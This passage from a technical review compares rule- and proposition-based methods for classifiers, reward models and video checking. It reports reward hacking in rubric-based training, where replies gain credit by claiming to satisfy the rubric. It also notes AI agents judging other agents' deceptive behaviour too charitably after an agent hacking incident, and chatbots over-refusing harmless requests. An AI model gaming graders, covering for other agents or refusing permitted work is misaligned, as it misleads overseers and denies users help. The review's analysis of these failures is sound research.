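| Seven tables, both limited to samples of 100 | 1,200 | 22.5 | 23.4 |
| Seven tables, both with full-data statistics | 1,200 | 21.7 | 22.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 750 | 19.2 | 29.0 |
| IMDb reviews | 750 | 24.8 | 34.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 750 | 19.6 | 28.8 |
| SMS spam | 750 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| YouTube spam | 750 | 8.3 | 34.0 |

On tabular data, the differences are small. In the second row, CLIPPER's prompt includes the best single test for each column, found by SLIPPER's search. Boosted stumps, a simple older method that adds up many one-question rules, also reached 21.7%. With 2,000 examples, SLIPPER did slightly better than CLIPPER.

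CLIPPER's lead on text is much larger. The YouTube result exaggerates it, because SLIPPER did unusually badly there and another older learner got only 6.6% wrong. But the lead on reviews is consistent, and CLIPPER's richer patterns don't fully explain it. When Kumar and colleagues restricted CLIPPER to SLIPPER's kind of rule, which tests whether certain words are present, it still got 16.4% wrong on average across the five datasets, compared with SLIPPER's 26.0%. Presumably the model can identify words that express disappointment without each one having to appear in a labelled review.

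This kind of knowledge matters less for tabular data. When Kumar and colleagues replaced all column and category names with meaningless codes, the average error rose by only 1.1 points.

How the model is used also affects the error. With 1,200 examples from the tables, the same model had an error of 24.8% when it had to write a complete classifier at once and 22.4% when the same setup used repeated rounds. On a set of bank customers' questions, RuleChef, a system in which a model writes rules and then revises them, got 39.7% wrong after 200 examples, compared with 8.0% for CLIPPER. Replacing Flash-Lite with any of five other models changed the result by at most about 1.5 points.

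*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to patient records. A language model drafts a Python program from statistics and medical knowledge, then makes small edits in response to the program's errors. The paper reports results comparable to those of conventional methods, with the clearest advantages on small or very unbalanced datasets.

### A rule that anyone can criticize

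CLIPPER can also learn to extract values from medical notes. Its Python functions got an F1 score, which combines missed and wrong values, of 93.7. This is close to the 95.3 of patterns that the researchers wrote with Claude Fable 5.1, a far stronger model. One learned rule returns "Female" as the patient's sex if the note contains the word "woman", "female" or "girl".

This rule works for most notes, but it would also fire on "a 60-year-old man who lives with a woman he met in hospital". Another rule may outweigh it, since CLIPPER adds up the weights behind each answer. Still, a reader can see the flaw without test data and predict which notes will trigger the rule wrongly.

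The rule sets are short, with a median of between 4.5 and 13.5 rules depending on the version and the amount of data, though one function may contain several conditions. CLIPPER's functions don't have individual names, so a reader has to read the code to learn what a rule does.

### Features that a model has to judge

In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) use a language model to propose ten yes-or-no features in English, such as "Contains anxiety/worry-related words". The same model then reads every example and marks each feature as present or absent. Logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, learns to predict the class from these marks.

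After each round, the model receives the misclassified examples, how often each feature was present in each class, and how much accuracy drops when each feature is left out. It keeps the useful features and replaces the others. The system accepts the new set only if it improves accuracy in cross-validation (repeated tests on held-out parts of the training data). The process runs for 15 rounds.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The single-shot features are the first ten the model proposes, without any feedback. In direct prompting, the model names the class.

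| Task | Single-shot features | Evolved features | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| Emotions in online comments | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| Credit risk | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |
| Average | 60.9 | 63.8 | 59.7 |

Evolution added 2.9 points on average over single-shot features. It did slightly worse on news, where the model's single-shot features were already good. The evidence is weak, because each dataset had only three test splits, and single-shot results varied by about six points between splits on two of the three tasks.

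Half the applicants in the credit task are at risk of default, so an accuracy of 50.7% is no better than guessing. Direct prompting put 77% to 85% of the applicants in the at-risk class. As Butler and colleagues point out, overall accuracy doesn't reveal this bias, but counting the model's answers for each class would, without any features.

The evolved credit features are mechanical. One is "Number Of Satisfactory Trades < 15", and another is true if the applicant uses more than 40% of their revolving credit. A credit officer can check either against the applicant's report. A program could evaluate both without error, but the system has a language model read the report and compare the numbers. CLIPPER, which does such comparisons in code, reached about 69% accuracy on the same credit data with 250 training examples. The two tests used different samples, so their results are only roughly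 comparable, but I see no evidence in them that the model's judgment helped here.

Some features for the other tasks are hard to check with code. One emotion feature is "Contains negation followed by positive words indicating sarcasm: not great, not nice". Code can find "not great", but it can't reliably tell whether the writer is being sarcastic. A news feature covers names of widely recognized companies, so the model has to decide whether a publicly traded football club counts. The English definition doesn't settle this, and the model's answer may depend on the rest of the article.

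### Code or a prompt

Suppose the household with the shoe custom wants to know which guests ask about it in their messages. A definition in code might search for the words "shoes", "slippers" or "barefoot". It would miss "Is yours a socks house?" and wrongly include "I've bought new running shoes". Anyone reading the definition could predict both mistakes. A model given the prompt "Is the guest asking whether to take their shoes off?" would probably classify both messages correctly. But nobody could tell from the prompt which messages it gets wrong, and its answers might change when the provider updates the model.

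Code can miss a lot in reviews. CLIPPER got a quarter of the IMDb reviews wrong even after 750 examples. Kumar and colleagues don't report how well Flash-Lite does when it reads the reviews itself, but it would probably do much better, because language models are generally good at judging sentiment.

Besides accuracy, it matters whether people can notice a model's bias. Kumar and colleagues mention an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. METR's researchers worked with AI agents to write simple text patterns for classifying messages from the agents in the incident. They didn't have AI agents classify the messages directly because METR had found that such agents described other agents' deceptive behavior too charitably. This kind of bias can go unnoticed across thousands of separate judgments,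 but a person has a chance of noticing it in a text pattern.

Code that defines a predicate doesn't show how its input data were produced. In the credit task, a reader can trace every rule to a column such as the number of satisfactory trades, but a credit agency decided what counts as satisfactory. Similarly, `rank(C1,R)` in ADVENT is reliable only because someone recorded the cards correctly.

Many systems will need some predicates defined in code and others judged by a model. VisualPredicator's programs already use code where it suffices and a VLM for the rest, while OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards have a language model grade propositions during training. For the credit features, a model could propose the features and code could then apply every threshold, but this isn't possible for the sarcasm feature. Butler and colleagues recommend checking the accuracy of such model-assigned labels separately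 from the accuracy of the final prediction, because a badly calibrated model can undermine otherwise transparent logic, but they don't report such a check for their own features.

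## Propositions as training rewards: OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

Butler and colleagues' system marks its features on every new case it classifies. Developers can also use propositions to reward a language model during training, and the finished model then answers without them. In 2024, OpenAI published one such method, Rule-Based Rewards, for teaching a chatbot when and how to refuse a request.

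Developers usually shape a chatbot's behavior with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare replies, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes how this process can fail to teach the chatbot a safety policy correctly. Some annotators who ranked replies about self-harm favored those with a US hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere. In another case, the comparisons for harmless requests included too few low-ranked refusals, and the chatbot refused every harmless request in the evaluation set, which the researchers discovered only after training.

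### What people write

The policy assigns each request one of three response types. A request for malware should get a hard refusal, a brief apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help. A user who talks about wanting to die should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help but gives no methods. Harmless requests, including those that only sound dangerous, should get a full answer.

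The researchers wrote 21 propositions about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language". For each response type, they specified which propositions should be true of a good reply and which should be false. These rules sort replies into five classes, from ideal to containing disallowed content, and so rank any two replies from different classes.

A language model, called the grader, detects the propositions. For each one, it receives a description with a few examples and answers yes or no. The probability of "yes" becomes a feature of the reply. The system also multiplies the relevant probabilities to estimate the probability of each of the five classes, which gives five more features. In total, there are 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for full answers.

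The total reward for a reply is

`R_tot = R_rm + sum of w_i φ_i`

where `R_rm` is the reward model's score, `φ_i` is feature number i and `w_i` is its weight.

### Three replies to a burglar

Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbor's house. The table scores three possible replies using four features. All the numbers are invented.

| | Weight | Polite refusal | Scolding refusal | Burglary instructions |
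|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Short apology | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Says it can't help | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Judgmental | −2.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Disallowed content | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| **Total reward** | | **2.30** | **0.85** | **−1.50** |

For the scolding refusal, the sum is 1.2 + 0.45 + 1.0 − 1.8 + 0 = 0.85. The reward model alone, trained only on helpfulness, gives the highest score to the instructions, but with the added terms the polite refusal scores highest.

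If the grader missed the scolding and gave "judgmental" a probability of 0.1, the second reply would get 2.45, more than the polite one, and training would make scolding more common.

### What the fitting step learns

The only thing this step learns is the weights. It needs ranked examples, which Mu and colleagues generated with a language model. For each of about 6,700 prompts there are four replies. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, one is ideal, two have flaws such as a judgmental tone, and one contains the disallowed content. For every pair in which reply `a` should rank above reply `b`, the loss is

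`max(0, 1 + R_tot(b) − R_tot(a))`

so the better reply has to win by at least one point. In the example, the polite refusal beats the scolding one by 1.45 points and the loss is zero. With a weight of −0.5 on "judgmental", the totals would be 2.45 and 2.20, and the loss would be 0.75. Fitting then pushes the weight down. It takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type would have been enough.

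An auditor can read from the weights how much each feature counts. In the example, a reply that is certainly judgmental loses two points, which the reward model's score would have to make up. A positive weight on "judgmental" for hard refusals would be suspicious. The real weights are harder to interpret because "judgmental" also affects the class probabilities, which spreads its influence over several weights.

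People could also set the weights by hand. With equally spaced weights for the five classes, the chatbot scored 93.1 or 92.9 on the paper's F1 measure (explained below), depending on how strongly the weights counted. With fitted weights, it scored 94.1. This chatbot was smaller than the one used for the main results.

The reward model is the less readable part of the sum. When the researchers left it out for safety-related prompts, the F1 fell from 94.1 to 92.7, and the chatbot refused slightly more harmless requests. A developer who strongly values an inspectable reward might accept that loss. However, even a fully readable reward only shows what training encouraged, and the resulting chatbot is still a neural network that is hard to inspect.

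### How often the grader is right

To tune the grader's prompts, researchers labelled the propositions by hand for a gold set of 518 replies. The table shows how often graders of four sizes matched these labels. The smallest used about 0.001% of the training compute of the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4.

| Grader | Average accuracy | "Contains disallowed content" | "Provides additional content" |
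|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 7.4% | 91.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 92.5% | 8.2% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 92.9% | 10.1% |
| Large | 93.6% | 96.9% | 88.8% |

The first two rows add up to about 100% in each of the last two columns, as they do for most of the 21 propositions. This would be expected if the two small graders mostly gave constant and opposite answers. In that case, always answering "no" would score about 92.5% on disallowed content, only about four points below the large grader. On "provides additional content", the large grader does worse than a constant answer would. Always answering "no" would also have scored well on ViPlan's `on` questions.

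The grader's lowest accuracy is 82.9%, on whether a reply fully complies with the request, which is the main thing a good answer to a harmless question should do. The prompts were tuned on the same gold set, so the figures may somewhat overstate the grader's accuracy.

An automatic system first has to decide which response type a prompt calls for. People agreed with 96% of its soft-refusal labels, 90% of its hard-refusal labels and 85% of its full-answer labels. A mistake here can be worse than a mislabeled proposition, because the system then applies the wrong ranking. If it mistakes a harmless question for a dangerous one, it will reward a refusal even if the grader labels every proposition correctly.

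### What the F1 of 97.1 measures

This F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of the trained chatbot's replies that contain no disallowed content and the share of harmless requests that it doesn't refuse. Members of the research team judged the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. CLIPPER's F1 score instead counts a classifier's mistakes.

| Training | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
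|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety feedback | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-Based Rewards gave the best balance, though not the safest chatbot. Human feedback produced no unsafe replies at all but many needless refusals.

An unsafe chatbot can also get a high F1. The percentages and their margins of error are consistent with 330 replies in total, 268 of them to harmless requests, so the first column apparently includes replies that were very unlikely to be unsafe. A chatbot that answered every dangerous request in full would therefore get about 81% in that column and an F1 of about 90. This helps explain why a chatbot with no safety training gets a higher F1 than the one with human feedback.

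A separate test used 790 unsafe requests from a public collection of conversations. By the grader's own labels, 69% of replies were free of disallowed content after training with helpfulness data only, 96% with Rule-Based Rewards and 99.8% with human feedback. Two other automatic classifiers ranked the three training methods in the same order.

### Rules written by a model

Mu and colleagues note that their method suits behavior that people can break into explicit, easily judged propositions, and that essay quality would be harder to break down this way. Most later methods have a language model write the propositions.

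Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. For any two replies to the same prompt, a small model called the Rule Adapter has learned to pick the five rules on which the replies' ratings differ most, with some preference for rules relevant to the prompt. A larger model rates both replies on those five rules, and the reply with the higher average counts as preferred. These preferences train an ordinary reward model.

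The resulting reward model scored 95.1 on the safety part of RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the right reply. The existing reward model it started from scored 92.7. Using all 100 rules gave 93.9, and using five random rules gave 93.3. The gain came mostly from a set of questions that a chatbot should decline, where the score rose from 77.2 to 91.2. On questions that only sound dangerous, the score fell from 96.4 to 93.2.

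Li and colleagues also relabelled a set of human preferences this way, and in most comparisons the reward models trained on the new labels scored higher. With 5,000 pairs, the new labels gave a score of 93.7, against 91.2 for the human labels. This is weak evidence that the rules produce better labels than people do, because about two thirds of the benchmark's items favor refusing, and the human labels gave higher scores on the rest (94.0 against 89.6).

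Choosing rules by the size of the difference can also favor rules the model has misapplied, because wrongly marking down one of two equally good replies creates a difference that makes the rule more likely to be chosen. An auditor can at least see which five rules decided each pair, though the reward model trained on the results is again a neural network.

*AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) extracts rules from existing preferences. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 explains why one reply in a pair is better, turns its reasoning into rules, and merges the duplicates. The reward is the share of rules a reply satisfies plus a reward model's score, so individual rules need no fitted weights. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a chatbot's replies with GPT-4's, the model trained with this reward won 21.6% of comparisons after a correction for length, compared with 16.8% for the best version without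 rules.

The grader was a small model, Llama 3 8B. When Wang and Xiong had it judge the same rule and reply 100 times with some randomness, it gave its more common answer about 83% of the time. They consider this consistent, but roughly one answer in six contradicted the majority. The grader's prompt also includes an instruction to count a rule as satisfied only if the reply is concise, so every rule has a second condition that doesn't appear in the list.

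### A rubric for every question

By 2026, this had grown into a family of methods that *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) calls rubric-guided. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good reply. The survey's general formula for the reward is a weighted sum of criterion scores, as in Rule-Based Rewards, but many newer methods use a new rubric written for each prompt.

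In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model uses a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient, one criterion requires the right formula and another requires a safe dose. The model labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

The paper compares two ways of computing the reward. In the explicit version, a grader judges each criterion separately, and the reward is the sum of the fixed weights of the criteria that are met. In the implicit version, the grader sees the whole rubric and gives the reply a single score from 1 to 10. The implicit version is harder to inspect but did better overall. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, the model trained with it scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9%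 for training with a grader that had no rubric. Training with rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, so the model-written rubrics were about as useful.

The explicit version can also make errors that a reader can spot. It adds 0.9 for each satisfied pitfall criterion, because the model is supposed to phrase these positively, as in "avoids misinformation". But a pitfall in the bicarbonate example begins "Does not mention the risks". Taken literally, this criterion would reward a reply for leaving out the warning.

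Anyone can find this mistake by reading the rubric, but the medical dataset alone has over 150,000 criteria. OpenAI's researchers wrote only 21 propositions, which a person can read in a few minutes.

Weights seem to matter little here too. The HealthBench score was 38.8% without the importance labels and 37.2% with them. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed points with a statistical model of the kind used to analyze exam questions. The model treats each verdict as evidence of a reply's quality and gives more influence to criteria that separate the current replies well. Training with this method gave an average score 1.7 points higher than a standard training method did.

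### Training against a grader's mistakes

A chatbot in training learns to produce more of whatever its grader rewards, including replies rewarded by mistake. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by training the same chatbot with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria for which a grader had newly given credit and had three frontier models judge the same replies on them. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

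They also compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 labels in each field. Macro-F1 here is the F1 score averaged over the "pass" and "fail" labels.

| Grader | Macro-F1 against experts, medicine | Macro-F1 against experts, science | New credits that were wrong, medicine | New credits that were wrong, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
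| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 | 15–21% | 19–28% |

Measured against the experts' judgments, the weak grader is only four to six points worse than the stronger one, but its share of wrong credits during training is about three times as high. Accuracy on a fixed sample of replies is therefore a poor guide to how well a grader will work in training, because training moves the chatbot towards replies that the grader misjudges. This presumably applies to OpenAI's 93.6% as well, although the human evaluation of the finished chatbot suggests that the grader's errors did not cause serious problems.

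The three frontier models are also an imperfect standard, since their macro-F1 against the experts was between 79.4 and 81.3, about the same as the stronger grader's. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes choosing a grader by its correlation with the majority verdict of three newer frontier models on 40 replies, so this check involved no human labels.

Both graders often mistakenly gave credit when a reply met only part of a criterion, only implied something it needed to state, or only addressed the right general topic. Replies can also gain credit by claiming to be correct or to meet the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that when another model regraded replies flagged for such claims, with instructions not to reward the claims alone, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

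### What the rubric leaves out

A better grader doesn't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. After a chatbot was trained with the stronger grader in medicine, frontier models judging with the rubric preferred its reply to the original chatbot's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original chatbot's reply on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about 1 point, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9.

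Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is the balance of the criteria. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards a reply for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% depends on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Long replies that mention everything do well under such a rubric. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training with a more balanced rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes the same weakness in rubrics that a model writes directly from a question. These rubrics can omit something essential or describe it only vaguely, so a poor reply can get full marks.

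Replies don't always get longer, though. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on about seven expert-curated criteria per prompt raised the average rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795, while replies became a third shorter. The researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model and to measure the gain, so the true improvement may be smaller.

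## Temporal rules over video and the cost of wrong labels

A grader in reinforcement learning judges each criterion once per reply. A video needs many more judgments, since an hour at one frame per second gives 3,600 frames, and a rule about what happens before or until something else depends on many of them. A group centred on the University of Texas at Austin has built several systems that check such rules on video. These systems take the rule from the user's query instead of learning it, but they show how a program can check a formula against labels that are only probably right.

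### From scores to an automaton

*Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding* (Choi, Goel and colleagues, 2024) presented NSVS-TL, which finds the scenes in a long video that fit a temporal formula. Video models of the time used a single network to process both the frames and their order, and did badly on long recordings. NSVS-TL instead uses a detector to analyze single frames and a program to keep track of time.

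The main example is a self-driving car's recording. The query asks for scenes in which a school zone sign and children are visible until the car leaves the zone, or as a formula:

`(sign AND children) U (NOT sign)`

The system handles it in four steps:

1. The detector scores each proposition in each frame. A raw score of 0.6 doesn't mean that the detector is right 60% of the time, so Choi and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve that converts scores into estimates of accuracy. Scores below a lower threshold become 0, and scores above an upper one become 1.
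2. A validation step drops frames that have no bearing on the formula.
3. For each remaining frame, the system adds one state for every combination of true and false propositions. With `n` propositions, that makes `2^n` states per frame. Together the states form a probabilistic automaton, a model that moves from state to state with given probabilities.
4. STORM, a standard model checker, computes how probable it is that the automaton satisfies the formula. If the automaton passes, the system returns its frames as a scene and starts again with an empty automaton.

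Suppose the calibrated scores for one frame are 0.9 for the sign and 0.7 for children. The four states then get these probabilities:

| State | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and children | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Sign only | 0.9 × 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Children only | 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.03 |

These probabilities depend only on the new frame, not on the previous state. If a child stands in view for ten frames and scores 0.9 in each, the automaton gives only a 35% chance (0.9^10) that the child was there throughout, even though a child visible in one frame is usually still there in the next. The upper threshold reduces this problem because scores rounded up to 1 don't lower the product.

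The formula also has a flaw. `p U q` is true whenever `q` is already true, so the formula holds at every frame without a school zone sign, including frames of motorway driving. Choi and colleagues start the automaton only when the detector finds both the sign and children, which presumably rules these matches out. Anyone who reused the formula with another checker would need to add that condition. The validation step is also flawed as written, because it keeps a frame only if every proposition scores above zero, which would discard the frame where the sign disappears.

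### Forty minutes of video

To test the effect of video length, Choi and colleagues used videos in which event A starts at the beginning and continues until event B at the end. GPT models received the same detections as a list and had to name the frames that satisfied the condition. GPT-3.5 got worse within 500 seconds of video, and GPT-4 declined sharply from about 1,000 seconds. NSVS-TL stayed steady up to 2,400 seconds (40 minutes). These GPT models are old, and a current one would probably handle a longer list, but a model checker tracks the sequence exactly at any length.

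The choice of detector mattered much more than length. The table gives F1 scores for "A until B", computed from missed and wrongly returned frames. The stitched videos are unrelated photographs joined together, while Waymo and nuScenes are collections of driving recordings.

| Detector | Stitched videos | Waymo | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, smallest version | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, medium version | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
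| YOLOv8, largest version | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

The formulas and the checker are the same in every row, so the whole difference on Waymo, from 0.20 to 0.83, comes from the labels. These are conventional object detectors, which recognize a fixed list of things such as cars and people. CLIP, the model in the comparison that can score any phrase against a picture, got 0.60 on the stitched videos, but Choi and colleagues didn't report its score on the driving data.

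A detector that processes one frame at a time can't label every event. Choi and colleagues note that it can detect "man on a horse" but not "man falling from a horse". Similarly, the hallway robot could tell from a single frame that a guest is in socks, but not whether a guest is taking her shoes off or putting them on.

### A formula from a question

*NeuS-QA* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach to answer questions about long videos, such as "After the man boarded the plane and sat down, what did he grab?" A language model extracts propositions from the question and writes the formula. A VLM then scores each proposition in each short window of frames by the probability it gives to "yes". The model checker finds a stretch of video that satisfies the formula, the system extends that stretch in both directions for context, and a VLM answers the question from the extended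 stretch.

The logic therefore only selects the clip given to the last VLM, which produces the answer on its own. A person can check whether that clip shows the man boarding and sitting down, but not how the VLM identified what he grabbed.

A language model's formula can also be wrong. Shah and colleagues use a question about a woman who pours hot water over granola, spoons yogurt into the bowl and then adds a topping. Their formula is

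`(pours_water AND spoons_yogurt) AND F places_topping`

Read literally, the formula requires her to pour the water and spoon the yogurt at the same moment, at the very start. In the paper's example video, she pours in frame 1 and spoons the yogurt in frame 21. `F(pours_water AND F(spoons_yogurt AND F places_topping))` would express the intended order. The system probably still works because it admits frames one by one if they show a relevant event and don't break the order so far. If so, the formula a person reads isn't quite the condition the system applies.

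The main test used questions about temporal order from LongVideoBench, whose videos are up to an hour long. The figures are the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

| Answering model | Whole video, sampled evenly | With NeuS-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 50.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | 58.3 |
| Aria | 53.1 | 58.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 53.1 | 58.8 |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 228 questions, which would mean that with GPT-4o the shorter clips corrected 42 wrong answers and made 22 right ones wrong. On CinePile, a set of film scenes, the gain with Qwen was only about three points.

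Shah and colleagues also replaced the formula and the automaton with a VLM that simply judged whether each segment was relevant. The results by video length were:

| Video length | NeuS-QA | VLM picks the segments |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 minutes | 61.3 | 42.7 |
| 10 to 60 minutes | 56.9 | 38.8 |

NeuS-QA scores slightly lower on the longer videos but still leads. The VLM's choices did worse than evenly sampled frames, on which GPT-4o scored 49.6.

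The detector mattered here too. The system scored 58.3 with InternVL2 8B and 52.6 with Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Shah and colleagues conclude that InternVL2 identifies propositions more accurately, though they didn't check its labels directly. When the models answered the questions themselves, Qwen did better than InternVL2 (50.4 against 45.6), so how well a model answers questions isn't a reliable guide to how well it labels.

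Accuracy on the final questions is also an indirect measure of label quality. Answers were 59% accurate with clips chosen by NeuS-QA and 52% accurate with clips chosen by people, probably because NeuS-QA's clips included more of the surrounding events. So a system can score well with a clip that doesn't match the formula's events very closely. Shah and colleagues say that the most common failures involve subtle, hidden or brief events. With several complex propositions, one missed detection can make the whole formula false.

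### Labelling fewer frames

NeuS-QA makes a separate query for each proposition in each window, an average of 1,206 queries per question. This makes it about 130 times slower than giving a VLM a few frames. Liang, Shah and colleagues (2026) developed *RT-NeuS* to speed this up. It first uses CLIP to discard frames that resemble none of the propositions. It then skips near-duplicates, which inherit the labels of the last distinct frame, and puts all propositions for a window into one query. The table gives the average time per question.

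| Video length | NeuS-QA | RT-NeuS |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 14 s | 8 s |
| 1 minute | 31 s | 10 s |
| 10 minutes | 320 s | 30 s |
| 1 hour | 936 s | 64 s |

Accuracy with InternVL2.5 8B rose from 61.9% to 67.1%, compared with 59.6% for the model alone. The gain came from cutting uneventful stretches out of the chosen clip, so that the answering VLM received more frames with relevant events. With the faster labelling alone, accuracy fell slightly, to 60.2%. The paper doesn't break accuracy down by length.

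On hour-long videos, the CLIP filter keeps about 26% of the frames. The system marks every proposition false in the other 74% without showing them to the VLM, so "false" may only mean "not checked". Liang and colleagues set the filter to keep doubtful frames, because no later step can recover a relevant frame that it discards. The shortcut is reasonable for questions about events that happened, but riskier for a formula that contains `NOT` or says that something never happens, since frames the VLM never examined would count as evidence for it.

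This paper's example formula also fails to enforce the order of events. For a man who finds branches, strips off the bark and then uses them, the formula is `(F finds AND F debarks) U uses`. A video in which he uses the branches before finding them also satisfies it.

Formulas can also help train models. *Incentivizing Vision Language Models to Search for Long Video Question Answering* (2026) introduces VSeek, which turns a query into a formula and uses that formula to reward a VLM during training. The paper claims that no earlier neuro-symbolic video method used temporal logic as a training signal. But *LASER* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had already used a language model to turn video captions into temporal formulas, then trained the detector to produce labels that make those formulas true. LASER reverses the usual order by using the formula to correct the labels, and no one has to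 label individual frames. Its detector can also learn any labels that fit the caption, much as the network in the Sudoku experiment learned `same_value` from valid boards.

### Searching for a formula that fits every trace

A robot that is supposed to discover the shoe custom has to find the formula from labelled traces, because it has no query to start from.

The exact method of *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, by Neider and Gavran, tries formula sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each size `n`, it writes a large problem in true-or-false logic and passes it to a solver. Neider and Roy describe the problem in two parts. The first specifies a formula with `n` nodes, through statements such as "node 3 is a U" or "the left child of node 3 is node 1". The second requires that formula to fit every example, using a variable for each node, trace and moment that represents a statement such as "the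 part of the formula that starts at node 2 is true of visit 5 at moment 3".

If the puzzle has a solution, the program reads the formula off it. If not, no formula of that size fits, and the program moves on to `n + 1`. The formula for the shoe custom has size 7 (three propositions plus `AND`, `implies`, `F` and `G`), so the solver has to rule out every smaller size first.

Neider and Gavran found that the method still recovered the right formulas when the data included an irrelevant proposition, comparable to `floor_is_carpeted`. Wrong labels are a harder problem because the learned formula must fit every trace, so a single mislabeled trace can exclude the right formula.

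### Twenty visits and an unreliable detector

Suppose the hallway robot has recorded twenty visits, all acceptable to the household and all consistent with the custom. In ten, there were shoes by the door and every visitor took theirs off. In the other ten, the mat was bare and all the visitors kept theirs on.

The robot's detector makes mistakes. When the mat is bare, it reports `shoes_at_door` 10% of the time, and when there are shoes, it misses them 20% of the time. It misses `shoes_off` 5% of the time and never reports it wrongly. To keep the arithmetic simple, each visit gets one label for each proposition, and errors are independent. The custom then appears broken in these cases:

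| What happened | Labels that break the rule | Chance per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Bare mat, visitor keeps shoes on | `shoes_at_door` wrongly reported | 0.10 |
| Shoes by the door, visitor takes shoes off | `shoes_at_door` reported, `shoes_off` missed | 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 |

An exact learner keeps the true rule only if the rule appears to hold in all twenty visits. The chance of that is 0.9^10 × 0.96^10, or about 23%, so the learner rejects the true rule about 77% of the time. The next table shows how this rate changes with the detector.

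| Detector | Chance that the learner rejects the true rule |
|---|---|
| As described | 77% |
| No misses for `shoes_off` | 65% |
| No false reports of `shoes_at_door` | 34% |
| No misses for `shoes_at_door` | 79% |
| Never reports `shoes_at_door` at all | 0% |

Removing the 20% misses, the detector's most frequent error, makes the result slightly worse because the rule is an implication. If the detector misses the shoes by the door, the condition is treated as false and the rule holds whatever the visitor does. If it falsely reports shoes there, the rule seems to require the visitor to take hers off. She had no reason to do so and kept them on, so she appears to have broken the rule.

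As the last row shows, if the detector never finds shoes by the door, the custom is compatible with any behaviour. Fitting all the data is therefore weak evidence for a rule unless its condition was often true.

Because of misses, a robot that enforces the rule would also stay silent in a fifth of the visits where it should speak. And if the household's custom is that people take off their shoes *only* if there are shoes by the door, a missed pair makes a guest who follows the custom appear to break it. The two-way version of the rule then appears broken in 23% of the visits with shoes, and an exact learner rejects it about 97% of the time.

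More data makes this learner do worse. With 200 visits instead of 20, the chance that it keeps the one-way rule is about one in two million. The learner might still return a formula, but the formula would have to fit the detector's errors using some other proposition, perhaps one about the weather that happened to differ on the days with errors.

### Never and eventually in long recordings

The example gave each visit a single label per proposition. A real recording has a label for every frame, so the effect of a wrong label depends on the temporal operator.

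Suppose everyone obeys the rule that nobody wears shoes on the carpet, `G(NOT shoes_on_carpet)`, but the detector wrongly reports shoes on the carpet in 2% of frames, independently. After 200 frames, which is just over a minute at NeuS-QA's sampling rate of three frames per second, the probability that the rule seems broken is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. Keeping the risk of a false alarm below 10% over an hour of video at one frame per second would require an error rate of about one frame in 34,000.

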